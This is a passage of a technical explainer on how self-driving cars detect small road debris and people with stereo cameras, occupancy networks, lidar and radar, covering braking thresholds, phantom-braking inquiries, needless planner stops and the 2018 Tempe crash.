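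To test this, Pinggera and colleagues recorded 112 stereo sequences in 13 street scenes, with 37 types of obstacle, and labelled every tenth image, 2,104 in total. The successes included the 5 cm obstacles at 20 m, but results over the whole test set were more modest. The software groups obstacle points into narrow upright boxes. At an average of three false boxes per image, the correct boxes covered about 40% of an obstacle's pixels. This figure doesn't measure how many obstacles were detected, because a method could reach 40% by covering part of every obstacle or all of some and none of others.

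The core of the method took about 50 milliseconds per image on a graphics card of the time, ten times faster than its predecessor. The speedup came from describing each plane with fewer numbers. Halving the image resolution saved more time but made detection worse, mainly for small obstacles at long distances.

### Stereo combined with a neural network

In *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Ramos, Gehrig and colleagues, largely the same team, added a neural network that works on a single image. It sorts pixels into free road, unexpected obstacle and background. Cars and pedestrians count as background because other software is supposed to find them. Unexpected obstacles have no particular appearance, but they are all small and at least partly surrounded by road, and the network can learn that.

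The fused system gives each candidate box three confidence values, one from the network (*a*), one from the plane test (*b*) and one from a simpler check of the disparities (*c*). With the researchers' settings, the combined confidence is

$$p = \frac{abc}{abc + (1-a)(1-b)(1-c)}$$

If the network gives 0.8 and the two stereo checks give 0.6 each, the result is 0.90, above the threshold of 0.7. If the network gives only 0.3 and the stereo scores stay the same, the result is 0.49 and the software drops the box. To favour detection, the researchers assumed that an obstacle was as likely as clear road before any evidence came in, although obstacles made up less than 1% of the data.

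| Method | Obstacles detected | False boxes per image | Images with a false box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane test alone | 55.4% | 0.57 | 28.0% |
| Network alone | 73.8% | 0.10 | 5.3% |
| Both must report | 42.1% | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| Either may report | 84.1% | 0.67 | 30.4% |
| Combined confidence | 82.8% | 0.50 | 24.4% |

The scoring was lenient. A single narrow box on an obstacle counted as a detection, and false boxes within 10 pixels of a real obstacle were ignored. Ramos and colleagues call the detection rates an approximate upper bound.

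The combined system detected more than 90% of obstacles up to 50 m away. A car that detects the bucket at 50 m can stop in time from about 78 km/h. The plane test alone detected more than 90% of obstacles taller than 20 pixels in the image, a size that the bucket reaches at about 43 m. It missed two objects 5 cm high at 42 m, where the disparity difference is only half a pixel, but the network found both. The network only partly marked a small child on a toy car because it had learned to treat people and vehicles as background, but the plane test detected the child clearly.

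Some obstacles are hard for both methods, though, so their misses overlap. The network missed 26.2% of the obstacles and the plane test missed 44.6%. If these misses were independent, the two methods combined would have missed 11.7%, but they missed 15.9%.

The plane test is better evidence against the sceptic than the network's results, because nobody trained the test on obstacles. The network's training set included 26 of the 35 test objects.

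On ordinary roads, Ramos and colleagues counted one false positive every 2 km, or about one a minute at 108 km/h. Many would probably be outside the car's path, but a planner still could not brake hard for every detection.

A later study with cheaper equipment shows how much detection depends on the cameras. *Depth and Image Fusion for Road Obstacle Detection Using Stereo Camera* (Perezyabov, Gavrilenkov and Afanasyev, 2025) used two off-the-shelf stereo cameras in an underground car park. The work probably dates from around 2022, when its cited web pages were last accessed. The cameras were fixed in position with the floor in view, and the targets were cones, people and boxes with sides of 10 or 20 cm. One channel of the software separated regions of the image by colour, and the other grouped points above the floor. Stereo alone could not distinguish objects smaller than 10 cm from noise,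 and the range was 10–15 m.

One of the two cameras has a baseline of 9.5 cm and, judging by its field of view, a focal length of about 670 pixels. Its disparities are therefore only about an eighth of those in *Lost and Found*. The study gives examples but no detection rates, so it provides little evidence about cars. It also rules out neural networks on the grounds that nobody knows an obstacle's size and shape in advance. This is close to the sceptic's reasoning, but the network that Ramos and colleagues had already trained in 2016 is evidence against it.

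### Filled cells instead of named objects

An occupancy network recovers shape without explicitly comparing two images. It divides the space around the car into small cells, called voxels, and predicts whether something occupies each one.

An image network first turns each camera's picture into a coarse grid of features, as a detector does. It then moves these features into three dimensions, a step called lifting. One common method is to estimate how likely each of several distances is for each patch of the picture. Suppose the network gives a patch on the bucket a 10% chance of being 19 m away, 70% for 20 m and 20% for 21 m. The software then copies the patch's features to all three places along the line of sight, with weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Another method is to calculate where each three-dimensional cell would appear in each camera's image and collect the features there.

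The network combines features from all cameras, and usually from earlier images, in the same grid. Further layers compare neighbouring cells and output the probability that each cell is filled. Many versions also predict what fills each cell and how it is moving. The planner can avoid filled cells even if the network has not classified what fills them.

The training labels often come from lidar on the recording car. Software combines the laser points from many scans into one 3D scene. It handles moving objects separately so that they don't leave a trail. A cell that contains points counts as filled, and a cell that laser pulses passed through counts as empty. Cells that no pulse reached are unknown, and training can leave them out. The finished network needs only cameras, and engineers can also avoid lidar in training by reconstructing the scene from video.

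With these labels, the cells a bucket occupies count as filled even if the bucket has no class name, so training raises the network's score for them. A detector's training would lower its score for the same bucket, because an unnamed object counts as background. The labels can still be wrong, for example if the laser hit the bucket only once and the software removed that point as noise. The network then learns that the cell is empty. A network that has learned to judge distance from familiar scenes may also misjudge the distance to an unfamiliar object, even if its labels don't include classes.

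Cell size is a more basic limit. Occ3D, a widely used public benchmark, uses 40 cm cells, and SurroundOcc, another well-known project, uses 50 cm cells. The bucket is slightly shorter than even the 40 cm cell. The scene-completion task of SemanticKITTI, an older lidar dataset, uses 20 cm cells, so the bucket is nearly two cells high and the paint can about one.

A few laser points may be enough to mark a cell as occupied, so a 40 cm cell can represent a bucket that doesn't fill it. However, the bottom layer of cells also contains the road. If the lowest cell begins 10 cm below the road surface, it holds the asphalt and the lower 30 cm of the bucket, and only the top 7 cm reaches into the next cell. The can, being shorter, fits entirely in the bottom cell. If the software gives each cell the label that most of its points have, it may well label the bottom cell "road".

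Smaller cells need more memory. A space 80 m long, 80 m wide and 6.4 m high contains 640,000 cells if each is 40 cm across, and 41 million if each is 10 cm across. A grid of this size centred on the car reaches only 40 m ahead, which is enough distance to stop from about 69 km/h. Designers can save memory by using fine cells only near the road surface, or only where a coarse grid has detected a possible object.

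Tesla described its occupancy network at its AI Day in September 2022. The network took video from the car's eight cameras and predicted, for every location around the car, the probability that something occupied it. It also predicted motion and a type, and the types shown included "low debris". Tesla said that the network ran about every 10 milliseconds on the car's computer and was trained on automatically labelled data. The company's support page on *Tesla Vision* adds that the network replaced the ultrasonic sensors, which had measured short distances around the car. Tesla therefore had a component intended for the case that the sceptic considers impossible. The presentation included demonstrations but no detection rates, so it doesn't establish how often the network finds a bucket at 50 or 100 m. The software may also have changed since 2022.

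### How many laser points land on a bucket

Lidar measures distance directly and emits its own light, so it needs neither texture nor daylight. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) recorded 70 sequences of unexpected objects with a lidar and eight cameras. Two show objects they came across on public roads, such as a bucket on a highway. For the other 68, they placed objects on quiet roads, including more buckets.

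Their lidar sends out 128 beams across a vertical angle of 45°, so the rows are about 0.35° apart. A scan has around 100,000 points, so the spacing from side to side is probably similar. These spacings allow an estimate of how many points land on the five-gallon bucket. The last column gives the number of pixels the bucket covers in the two-megapixel camera from the earlier examples.

| Distance | Rows of points on the bucket | Points on the bucket | Camera pixels |
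|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 6 | 29 | 5,900 |
| 20 m | 3 | 7 | 1,500 |
| 30 m | 2 | 3 | 650 |
| 50 m | 1.2 | 1 | 230 |
| 100 m | 0.6 | 0.3 | 60 |

At 23 m, where a car at 50 km/h has to brake, five or six points land on the bucket. At 90 m, the laser hits it in roughly one scan out of three. The returns also weaken with distance. Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, model the returned intensity as

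$$i = \frac{\rho \cos\theta}{d^2}$$

where ρ is the reflectivity of the surface, θ the angle at which the beam meets it and *d* the distance. By this formula, a bucket at 100 m returns a 25th of the intensity that it returns at 20 m, and a black bucket much less than a white one.

Other lidars concentrate their points ahead of the car and have a longer range. Klemp, Ebner and colleagues (2026), in *A2RL Vmax*, used three such sensors on driverless racing cars. Beyond 80 m, most of the other racing cars received fewer than 100 points, and at 200 m some received only 10. If a racing car presents roughly two square metres to the sensor, the bucket presents about an eighteenth of that, so it would get at most five or six points at 80 m and usually none at 200 m. That is several times as many points as the 128-beam sensor would put on the bucket, but still far fewer than the number of camera pixels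 covering it.

### When software removes the bucket with the road

By default, Autoware removes the ground points from lidar data. If the software estimates the ground's position accurately, this should leave every obstacle, whatever its kind, which is why the sceptic expects lidar to succeed where a camera fails. However, an error of half a degree in the road's slope puts the estimated surface 44 cm too high or too low at 50 m, which is more than the height of the bucket. The software then either removes the bucket along with the road, if the estimate is too high, or mistakes bare road for an obstacle, if it is too low.

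Nekrasov and colleagues tried Patchwork++, a well-known program for removing the ground. It worked well at short range, but farther away it often reported obstacles that weren't there or treated real objects as ground. They also found its settings very hard to tune for different terrain.

A network can instead give each laser point a score for how poorly it fits the known classes. In the first results, the best of five simple methods, an ensemble of three networks, reached an average precision of only 5.2% on the test set. Precision fell with distance, from 8.5% for points between 10 and 20 m away to 0.4% between 30 and 40 m and 0.03% between 40 and 50 m. In one scene, a network confidently labelled a chair on the road as a vehicle, which would still give the car a reason to brake.

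Newer methods do much better. These are results on the validation set, where on average only about 45 of the 99,000 scored points in a scan belong to an unexpected object:

| Method | Sensors | Average precision | Normal points wrongly marked at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, Nekrasov and colleagues | Lidar | 6.9% | 37.3% |
| LIDO, Mosco and colleagues | Lidar | 27.5% | 34.9% |
| ReinSeg | Lidar and cameras | 35.7% | 10.6% |
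| NDP | Lidar | 74.2% | 1.4% |

LIDO learns a typical feature pattern for each known class and gives a high score to points that match none of them, so it needs no examples of unknown objects. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) added eight cameras to LIDO. Average precision rose by 8.1 percentage points, of which 5.7 came from the images and the rest from adapting the lidar part to the new recordings. The images probably contribute more about the scene than about the object itself, because ReinSeg reduces each camera picture to a grid of 8 × 14 patches. Each patch covers about 138 × 151 pixels of the original, far more than a distant bucket does.

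The largest improvement came from better training. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes NDP, which learns from artificial bumps. During training, the software picks a patch of road in a real scan, raises some of its points in a smooth random pattern and labels the bump as unknown. Average precision was 67.1% when these bumps were the only examples of unknown things, and 2.1% when the only examples were leftover objects in existing datasets, such as rubbish bins and parking meters. A network can evidently learn to recognise that something rises from the road without being shown any particular object.

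Even NDP is far from reliable enough to trigger the brakes by itself. At the threshold that catches 95% of the points on unexpected objects, it wrongly marks about 1,400 normal points per scan as unexpected. On the hidden test set, average precision was 61.3%, and the method found only 25.6% of the objects when a detection had to overlap the object's points by at least half. That figure understates how often the method noticed something, because a detection of an object with only ten points can fail this test if a few points fall on the wrong side of the boundary. Li and colleagues also show an ordinary lidar network labelling an armchair in the road as "road", so the mistake that sceptics attribute to cameras can also happen with precise distance measurements.

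### Radar and plastic

Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and closing speed of whatever reflects them. It works in darkness and fog, but an empty plastic bucket is hard for it to detect because radio waves pass through thin plastic with little reflection. A metal paint can or a bucket full of water-based paint reflects them much better. Radar could therefore help distinguish a full bucket from an empty one, which a camera can't do from a single image.

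Perezyabov and colleagues write that Doppler radars, which detect movement, cannot register static objects. This applies to a fixed roadside radar that ignores everything with zero speed. A radar on a moving car does measure a closing speed for a bucket in the road, but the asphalt, guard rail and signs ahead have nearly the same one. Many radars also have coarse angular resolution. At 100 m, one degree spans 1.7 m, which is wide enough to merge the bucket with whatever stands beside it. Older automotive radars also measure height poorly or not at all. The software can avoid braking for drain covers and bridges by ignoring weak stationary echoes, but it will then ignore the bucket too. Newer radars that also measure height reduce this problem, but plastic still reflects their signal weakly.

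### Are cameras enough for a bucket?

The main argument for cameras is their resolution. A two-megapixel camera has about 200 pixels on the bucket for every point from the 128-beam lidar. Pinggera and colleagues chose cameras in 2016 because sensors that measure distance directly had low resolution and were expensive, and low resolution is still a drawback for small objects. Nekrasov and colleagues ran four image-based methods on their front camera and got average precision between 27% and 37%, compared with at most 7% for their lidar methods. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because they scored the image methods only on the area in front of the car, and NDP has since done twice as well with lidar alone.

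Lidar's supporters emphasise that it measures distances, which a camera has to infer. Nekrasov and colleagues argue that it has a longer range than cameras, measures distance more precisely and is less sensitive to lighting. Measuring distance helps with a grey bucket on grey asphalt, which may hardly differ from the road in an image but still stands 37 cm above it. A few laser points at different heights also show whether a camera has seen a low box or a flat sheet of cardboard. However, the advantage in range applies mainly to large objects. On the truck recordings, lidar was far better than cameras at locating vehicles beyond 150 m, but a vehicle has many times the area of a bucket for the laser to hit.

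A second sensor also introduces errors of its own. In the study by Ramos and colleagues, accepting detections from either method raised the detection rate from the network's 74% to 84%, but produced more than six times as many false boxes. The value of adding lidar to a camera system for small debris therefore depends on how well the software combines the two sensors and whether they miss different buckets.

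Lidar can register a solid object without identifying it, and so can cameras, contrary to what the sceptic thinks. Stereo cameras did so in 2016, reliably enough for town speeds if one ignores the false positives. At 50 km/h, either sensor can provide enough data to detect the bucket, and lidar helps most when the bucket is hard to see against the road. At 108 km/h, a 128-beam lidar like the one in these tests hits the bucket too rarely to make up for a camera that misses it. A camera with a longer lens, or a lidar that concentrates its beams on the road ahead, would help more.

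## From a detection to a decision to brake

The sceptic's last premise, that a car does not avoid what no part of the driving stack reports, is nearly always true for a modular stack. But the car does not always avoid what some part of the stack does report. A stereo camera can report something 37 cm high in the lane and the car may still drive into it, because the software between the detector and the brakes deliberately discards many detections, including some of real objects.

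### How a correct detection disappears

Detections must first pass a confidence threshold. If engineers set it at 0.5, a bucket that scores 0.45 never reaches the tracker. The score can't be read as a probability, because boxes that score 0.45 might be right nine times out of ten on a dry day and one time in ten in the rain. Engineers can correct for this by comparing scores with labelled recordings, but only if the recordings contain enough buckets.

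Tracking can lose a bucket that the detector found in every image. Many trackers link two detections only if their boxes overlap. If a bump pitches the car at 5 degrees per second, the view shifts by about 10 pixels between images taken a twentieth of a second apart. A bucket 100 m away is only 8.5 pixels high, so its two boxes don't overlap. A simple tracker then treats the detections as two objects that each appeared once, and drops both. Software that measures the car's pitching can correct for this shift.

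Another filter keeps only objects in the car's path. If the car's estimated heading is off by half a degree, the estimated position of an object 90 m away shifts sideways by 79 cm. A bucket half a metre from the middle of the path can then appear to be 1.3 m from it, just outside the path of a car 1.85 m wide.

Each filter is sensible on its own, but the losses compound. If five filters each keep 95% of real buckets and their errors are independent, only 77% get through all five.

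### When braking is worth it

How strict the filters should be depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let *p* be the probability that the reported obstacle is real, *C*<sub>false</sub> the cost of braking for nothing and *C*<sub>hit</sub> the cost of hitting a real obstacle. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) *C*<sub>false</sub>, and driving on has an expected cost of *p* *C*<sub>hit</sub>. Braking is the better choice when

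$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{hit}}}$$

On an empty road, needless braking costs a jolt and a few seconds. Call that 1, and suppose that hitting a full bucket of paint costs 50 and hitting an empty one 5. With a truck close behind, suppose that hard braking has a 2% chance of causing a rear-end crash that costs 1,000. That adds 20 to the cost of braking. All these costs are invented, but the thresholds show how much the situation matters:

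| Situation | Cost of needless braking | Cost of hitting the bucket | Brake if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road, full bucket | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Empty road, empty bucket | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Truck close behind, full bucket | 21 | 50 | 30% |
| Truck close behind, empty bucket | 21 | 5 | 81% |

The planner usually can't know whether the bucket is full. If full and empty are equally likely, the average penalty for hitting it is 27.5. The threshold on the empty road is then 3.5%, much closer to the threshold for a full bucket than for an empty one.

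The formula assigns no loss to braking for a real bucket. This is wrong when there is a truck behind, because the truck is just as likely to hit the car whether the bucket is real or not. Braking then carries a loss of 21 in either case, so it is justified for the full bucket only if *p* > 21/50, or 42%. For the empty bucket, the threshold would be 21/5, which is more than 1, so hard braking is wrong even if the planner is certain that the bucket is there.

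A single fixed threshold is therefore a poor design. A planner can also adjust how strongly it responds. Suppose a car at 108 km/h slows gently, at 1.5 m/s², for one second while the software collects more evidence. If the car then has to brake hard, its total stopping distance is about 8 m shorter than if it had kept its speed during that second.

### How false positives add up

Pinggera and colleagues reported their main result at a setting with three false boxes per image. At 20 images a second, that makes

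$$3 \times 20 \times 3{,}600 = 216{,}000$$

false boxes an hour before filtering. Real debris is so rare by comparison that nearly every box is false.

The same thing happens with a much better detector. Suppose that a car meets one real obstacle in 100,000 seconds of driving, which is about 3,000 km at 108 km/h. The detector reports 90% of the real obstacles and gives a false report in 0.1% of the other seconds. The probability that a given report is real is

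$$p = \frac{0.9 \times 0.00001}{0.9 \times 0.00001 + 0.001} \approx 0.9\%$$

That is too low for hard braking even on the empty road. If false reports fall to 0.01% of seconds, *p* rises to about 8%, which is enough to brake on the empty road but not in front of the truck. The car would then brake needlessly about once every three hours. By the invented figures, this is still worthwhile because eleven jolts do less harm than one collision with a full bucket, but many owners would switch the system off.

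Filtering over time greatly reduces the number of false reports if the errors are random. Suppose each false box has a 5% chance of being matched by another at the same place in the next image, and the software waits for five detections in a row. The 216,000 false boxes then produce between one and two false reports an hour. But if only 1% of the boxes come from things fixed to the road, such as an asphalt patch, that each stay in view for two seconds, those boxes alone produce 54 false reports an hour.

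Waiting for five images in a row takes at least 0.2 seconds from the first detection to the fifth. At 108 km/h the car covers 6 m in that time. If the bucket first became detectable at the last moment when braking could still prevent a collision, the car reaches it at

$$v = \sqrt{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2 \times 6\ \text{m}} \approx 8.5\ \text{m/s}$$

or about 31 km/h. With a wait of half a second, it hits the bucket at 48 km/h.

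The rule also delays the detection of a real bucket. If the detector finds the bucket in 80% of images, independently for each image, the chance that it finds it in all five of five images is 33%. Requiring only three detections out of five raises the chance of accepting the bucket to 94%, but also lets more false detections through.

### Phantom braking

Drivers call it phantom braking when a car slows sharply for no visible reason. In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. It closed the inquiry in June 2026 with *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which reports 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 incidents in Tesla's records, with no collisions. Typically the car lost 10 to 20 mph at highway speed within one to three seconds. Those ranges imply anything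 from mild braking at 1.5 m/s² to hard braking at 8.9 m/s², which is harder than the braking assumed in the stopping distances above.

Many drivers reported sunny weather and shadows on the road, which fits the errors that appearance methods make. Some of Tesla's data also matched its switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, and NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Publicity affected the number of complaints, so the fall may exaggerate the improvement. The counts also don't measure how many real obstacles the cars miss, which a higher threshold would increase. NHTSA closed the inquiry because it saw little danger, but noted that the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

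Honda's case looks more serious. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reports an inquiry into about 3 million vehicles whose emergency braking system, drivers say, activated for no reason. NHTSA had 1,294 complaints about the system, and these complaints and Honda's own records together included 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related. Honda replied that some customers may not have understood the system's limits. In July 2026, American Honda's *Product Update* (2026) offered new software for some of these models because "software programming issues" could cause unexpected deceleration. Another Honda bulletin describes updates that adjust the braking threshold in cars already sold, changing when the driver-assistance system slows the car or by how much.

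A car can also brake needlessly for something that is really there. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) found that hard braking by vehicles from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles. NHTSA's recall notice lists a motorcyclist approaching fast from behind and a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk as examples of what the vehicles braked for. In such cases the system can perceive the road user correctly but wrongly predict a collision.

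Sudden braking and swerving can injure the people inside a car even if nothing hits it. The news site TechCrunch obtained American workplace-safety records that list at least 24 such injuries to test drivers at Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. Zoox drivers said their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026. According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, the firm that employs Waymo's test drivers reported 11 injuries for 2025, and a driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after one unexplained braking event.

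Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* adds that the cause was often debris that didn't exist, and that the records are incomplete because employers don't have to report every injury. The injury counts can't be turned into a rate because the distance driven isn't given, but they show that *C*<sub>false</sub> can include injury, even on an empty road.

### Boxes beside the road

Perfect detection would not end needless stops. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) tested whether a self-driving car's planner can stop the car for harmless objects even when they are detected correctly. They examined three planners from two open-source driving stacks, Apollo and Autoware. All three used rules written by programmers.

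The program PlanFuzz automatically searches for cases where a planner stops needlessly. It uses a set of conditions under which the planner should carry on, for example that no stationary object lies inside the lanes the car will use. PlanFuzz places boxes, parked bicycles, vehicles or pedestrians in a simulated scene and moves any that break these conditions. It then runs the planner and measures how close the planner's calculations came to a decision to stop. It keeps the placements that came closest, varies them and tries again.

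The search started from 11,912 situations in eight kinds of driving scenario and found nine flaws, at least one in every planner. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. Wan and colleagues attribute one flaw to a probable programming error and the other eight to excessive caution.

One of Apollo's rules shows how easily this happens. The planner kept 0.4 m clear of every stationary object, and assumed that the car was 2.11 m wide. If two cardboard boxes stand just outside the edges of a lane 2.7 m wide, the planner calculates

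$$2.7 - 2 \times 0.4 = 1.9\ \text{m}$$

of usable width and concludes that the lane is blocked, although it is empty. The boxes could even be up to 5 m apart along the road. On a road with a single lane, the car would wait for good.

At all-way stops, where drivers go in order of arrival, Apollo treated any bicycle within 5 m of a lane's centre as waiting its turn, so two bicycles parked off the road were enough to keep the car at the stop line forever.

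The team also tested Autoware with real sensor data. They marked out a lane 3.5 m wide in a car park, placed a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it, and manually drove a car with lidar along the lane. In every recorded frame, Autoware detected both objects correctly and its planner decided to stop.

PlanFuzz searches for failures, so the study can't show how often they happen in traffic. Engadget goes too far in citing it as evidence that self-driving cars often make such stops. The tested software is several years old, and commercial planners may differ, but in any of them a smaller safety margin would reduce needless stops and leave less room for errors in the position of a real obstacle. Wan and colleagues suggest making the margin depend on speed, since a slow car needs less room.

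### Over, round or stop

Stopping is only one of the car's options. It can drive over a low object, steer round a tall one, or hit something soft. To steer round a bucket in the middle of its path, a car 1.85 m wide has to move about 1.4 m sideways, which leaves a gap of 30 cm. If the tyres push the car sideways at acceleration *a* for half of the manoeuvre and straighten it during the other half, a sideways shift *y* takes

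$$t = 2\sqrt{\frac{y}{a}}$$

At 3 m/s², a brisk but controllable swerve, that is 1.4 seconds. With the same half-second delay as before, the distances are:

| Speed | To stop | To steer round the bucket |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 26 m |
| 80 km/h | 52 m | 41 m |
| 108 km/h | 90 m | 56 m |
| 130 km/h | 127 m | 67 m |

Above about 60 km/h, a car can steer round the bucket in less distance than it needs to stop. At 108 km/h, it can wait to steer until the bucket is 15 pixels high in the two-megapixel image, whereas it would have to start braking at 9 pixels. But in a lane 3.5 m wide, moving 1.4 m from the centre puts the car nearly 60 cm into the next lane, so the planner has to check that the next lane is free before the car swerves.

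The system needs an accurate height estimate to decide whether the car can drive over an object. A one-gallon paint can lying on its side is only about 3 cm too tall to fit under a Model 3. At 50 m, those 3 cm span 1.3 pixels in the image, so a two-pixel error could make the car drive over a can that doesn't fit. A 5 cm high plank fits under the car, but the wheels have to pass on either side of it, and a nail in it can still puncture a tyre.

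Height isn't enough to decide whether to brake for a soft object such as an inflated plastic bag, and neither lidar nor stereo cameras measure stiffness. The wind from passing traffic moves a light bag but not a full bucket, so movement is a clue, although a bag caught on something may stay still.

Recognising an obstacle is often the best substitute for measuring its weight. If the network identifies a cardboard box, a tyre or a dead animal, the planner can roughly estimate what a collision would do. Recognition also helps with prediction, since a live animal, unlike a bucket in still air, may move into the path the planner has just chosen. The car can therefore decide to slow down without knowing what an obstacle is, but that knowledge matters much more for choosing what to do next. When the planner's estimates are uncertain, slowing early is usually safest if no one is close behind, because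 it keeps the other options open.

### Models that copy human drivers

An end-to-end model can learn to make this choice without a written rule. In the simplest version, each training example pairs camera images with the path that a human driver took over the next few seconds. If **y**<sub>t</sub> is the car's recorded position at time *t* and **ŷ**<sub>t</sub> the position that the model predicts, training reduces

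$$L = \sum_t \lVert \hat{\mathbf{y}}_t - \mathbf{y}_t \rVert^2$$

This loss contains no list of classes. Suppose a driver in a recording steers 1.4 m round a bucket that nobody labelled. A model that predicts a straight path has a large error, and training adjusts it to use whatever in the images predicts the swerve, including the bucket's pixels. An ordinary detector trained on the same images would learn to treat the bucket as background. If the recordings also show drivers steering round ladders, boxes and tyres, the model may learn to avoid objects in a way that generalises to buckets, and the sceptic's last premise would then be false.

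However, the driving data contains few examples of drivers avoiding debris for a model to imitate. With one obstacle in 100,000 seconds and an avoidance manoeuvre of three seconds, only 0.003% of the driving shows how to do it. A model that ignores every obstacle and is 1.4 m off throughout those manoeuvres adds about 0.00006 m² to its average squared error. If its ordinary error is 30 cm (0.09 m² squared), the failure raises that average by less than 0.1%, which gives training almost no signal to correct it.

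Large fleets can overcome this. At the same rate, a fleet that drives a million kilometres a day would meet more than 300 such obstacles daily, and engineers can select clips of them and show them to the model far more often. To find the clips, engineers can search the driving records for sudden swerves or hard braking, which is easier than searching for the bucket itself.

The recorded drivers also take different paths around the bucket. If half of them pass it 1.4 m to the left and half 1.4 m to the right, the average path is a straight line through the bucket. That line has an expected squared error of 1.96 m², compared with 3.92 m² for either path the drivers took, so minimising the simple loss favours driving into the bucket. Many newer models avoid this by predicting several possible paths with a probability for each, so they can represent passing on the left and passing on the right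 separately.

Other recordings train the model to associate steering with the wrong cause. A driver may start to steer while the bucket is still too small to see in the model's shrunken images, so the model is trained on a swerve with no visible cause. A driver may also follow the car ahead around an obstacle, and the model can learn to copy that car without using the obstacle's pixels. It then does well in traffic but fails when there is no car ahead to follow around the bucket.

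Imitation also teaches the model little about recovering from mistakes, because careful drivers rarely demonstrate it. If the model steers a little late, it ends up closer to the bucket than any driver in its training data, and its next decision is less reliable. Training in simulation can supply these situations, with a penalty for collisions and a smaller one for needless braking. The ratio of the penalties then takes the place of the braking rule in setting when the model brakes, though nobody can read the resulting threshold directly from the network.

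Comparing a model's planned path with a recorded drive shows little about how it handles debris. In the 2026 truck experiment by Ghilotti and colleagues, the end-to-end model's planned positions were off by 2 m on average, which is more than the sideways movement needed to avoid a bucket. Some of that error is probably along the road and harmless, but an average doesn't distinguish a plan that is slightly slow from one that hits an object. A more informative test is to let the model drive with a bucket in its path, then repeat the run without the bucket to check that the car wouldn't have slowed down anyway.

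Engineers can back up the driving model with a separate braking system. According to NHTSA's closing document, automatic emergency braking in Tesla's cars keeps monitoring the road whether or not the driver-assistance system is steering. Such a system can stop the car for an obstacle that the main driving software has not responded to, if its threshold is low enough for a bucket to trigger braking.

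## When a person is not classified as a person

To avoid a bucket in the lane, the planner mainly needs its position and size, because the bucket stays still. A person can walk, so the software also has to predict where they will be in two or three seconds, and it bases that prediction largely on the label the perception system assigns. If that label is wrong, the car can detect someone more than 100 m ahead and still hit them, as a test car did in Arizona in 2018.

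### What the label changes

Prediction software typically assumes that a car keeps to its lane, that a cyclist rides along the road and that a pedestrian may cross it. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs 23 m to stop, and covers that distance in 1.7 seconds if it doesn't brake. In that time, someone walking at 1.4 m/s moves 2.3 m, enough to step off the kerb and into the car's path. If the software has labelled that person as a fixed object, it predicts no movement.

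The label also affects how much room the car leaves and whether it yields. A planner can pass a bucket with 30 cm to spare, but it has to leave a wider gap for a person, who might stumble or step sideways. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) quotes a California rule that drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk must slow down or do whatever else the pedestrian's safety requires. A planner can apply that rule only to something perception has labelled as a pedestrian.

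Emergency braking can also depend on how an object is classified. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Arizona collision, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the braking system that Volvo had built into the car. The system could brake for vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and large animals, and could reduce the car's speed by up to 45 km/h for a pedestrian and up to 48 km/h for a cyclist. The description does not mention braking for debris.

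### Four different errors

The perception system can fail to detect the person, and the planner then acts as if no one were there. It can also detect the person but classify them as an unknown object, which gives the planner a place to avoid but no indication that the object may move.

The software can also assign a person to the wrong class. If it mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist, there is still a strong reason to brake, but if it labels the pedestrian a vehicle, it may predict movement along the lane instead of across it. The class can also change from image to image. This can be worse than a consistently wrong label if the software discards the person's earlier positions at each change, because it needs them to calculate speed and direction.

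Tests of pedestrian detectors usually count a person as missed if no "pedestrian" box matches them in a single image. This count doesn't show whether another part of the driving system reported an unknown object there, or whether the label would have changed in the next image.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV run by Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit street where there was no crosswalk. The SUV carried a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and a test operator sat behind the wheel. A radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the SUV was travelling at about 71 km/h. By the recorded speeds, it was still about 110 m from the point of impact, so a late detection can't explain the collision.

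The NTSB lists how the software classified the woman and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
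| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

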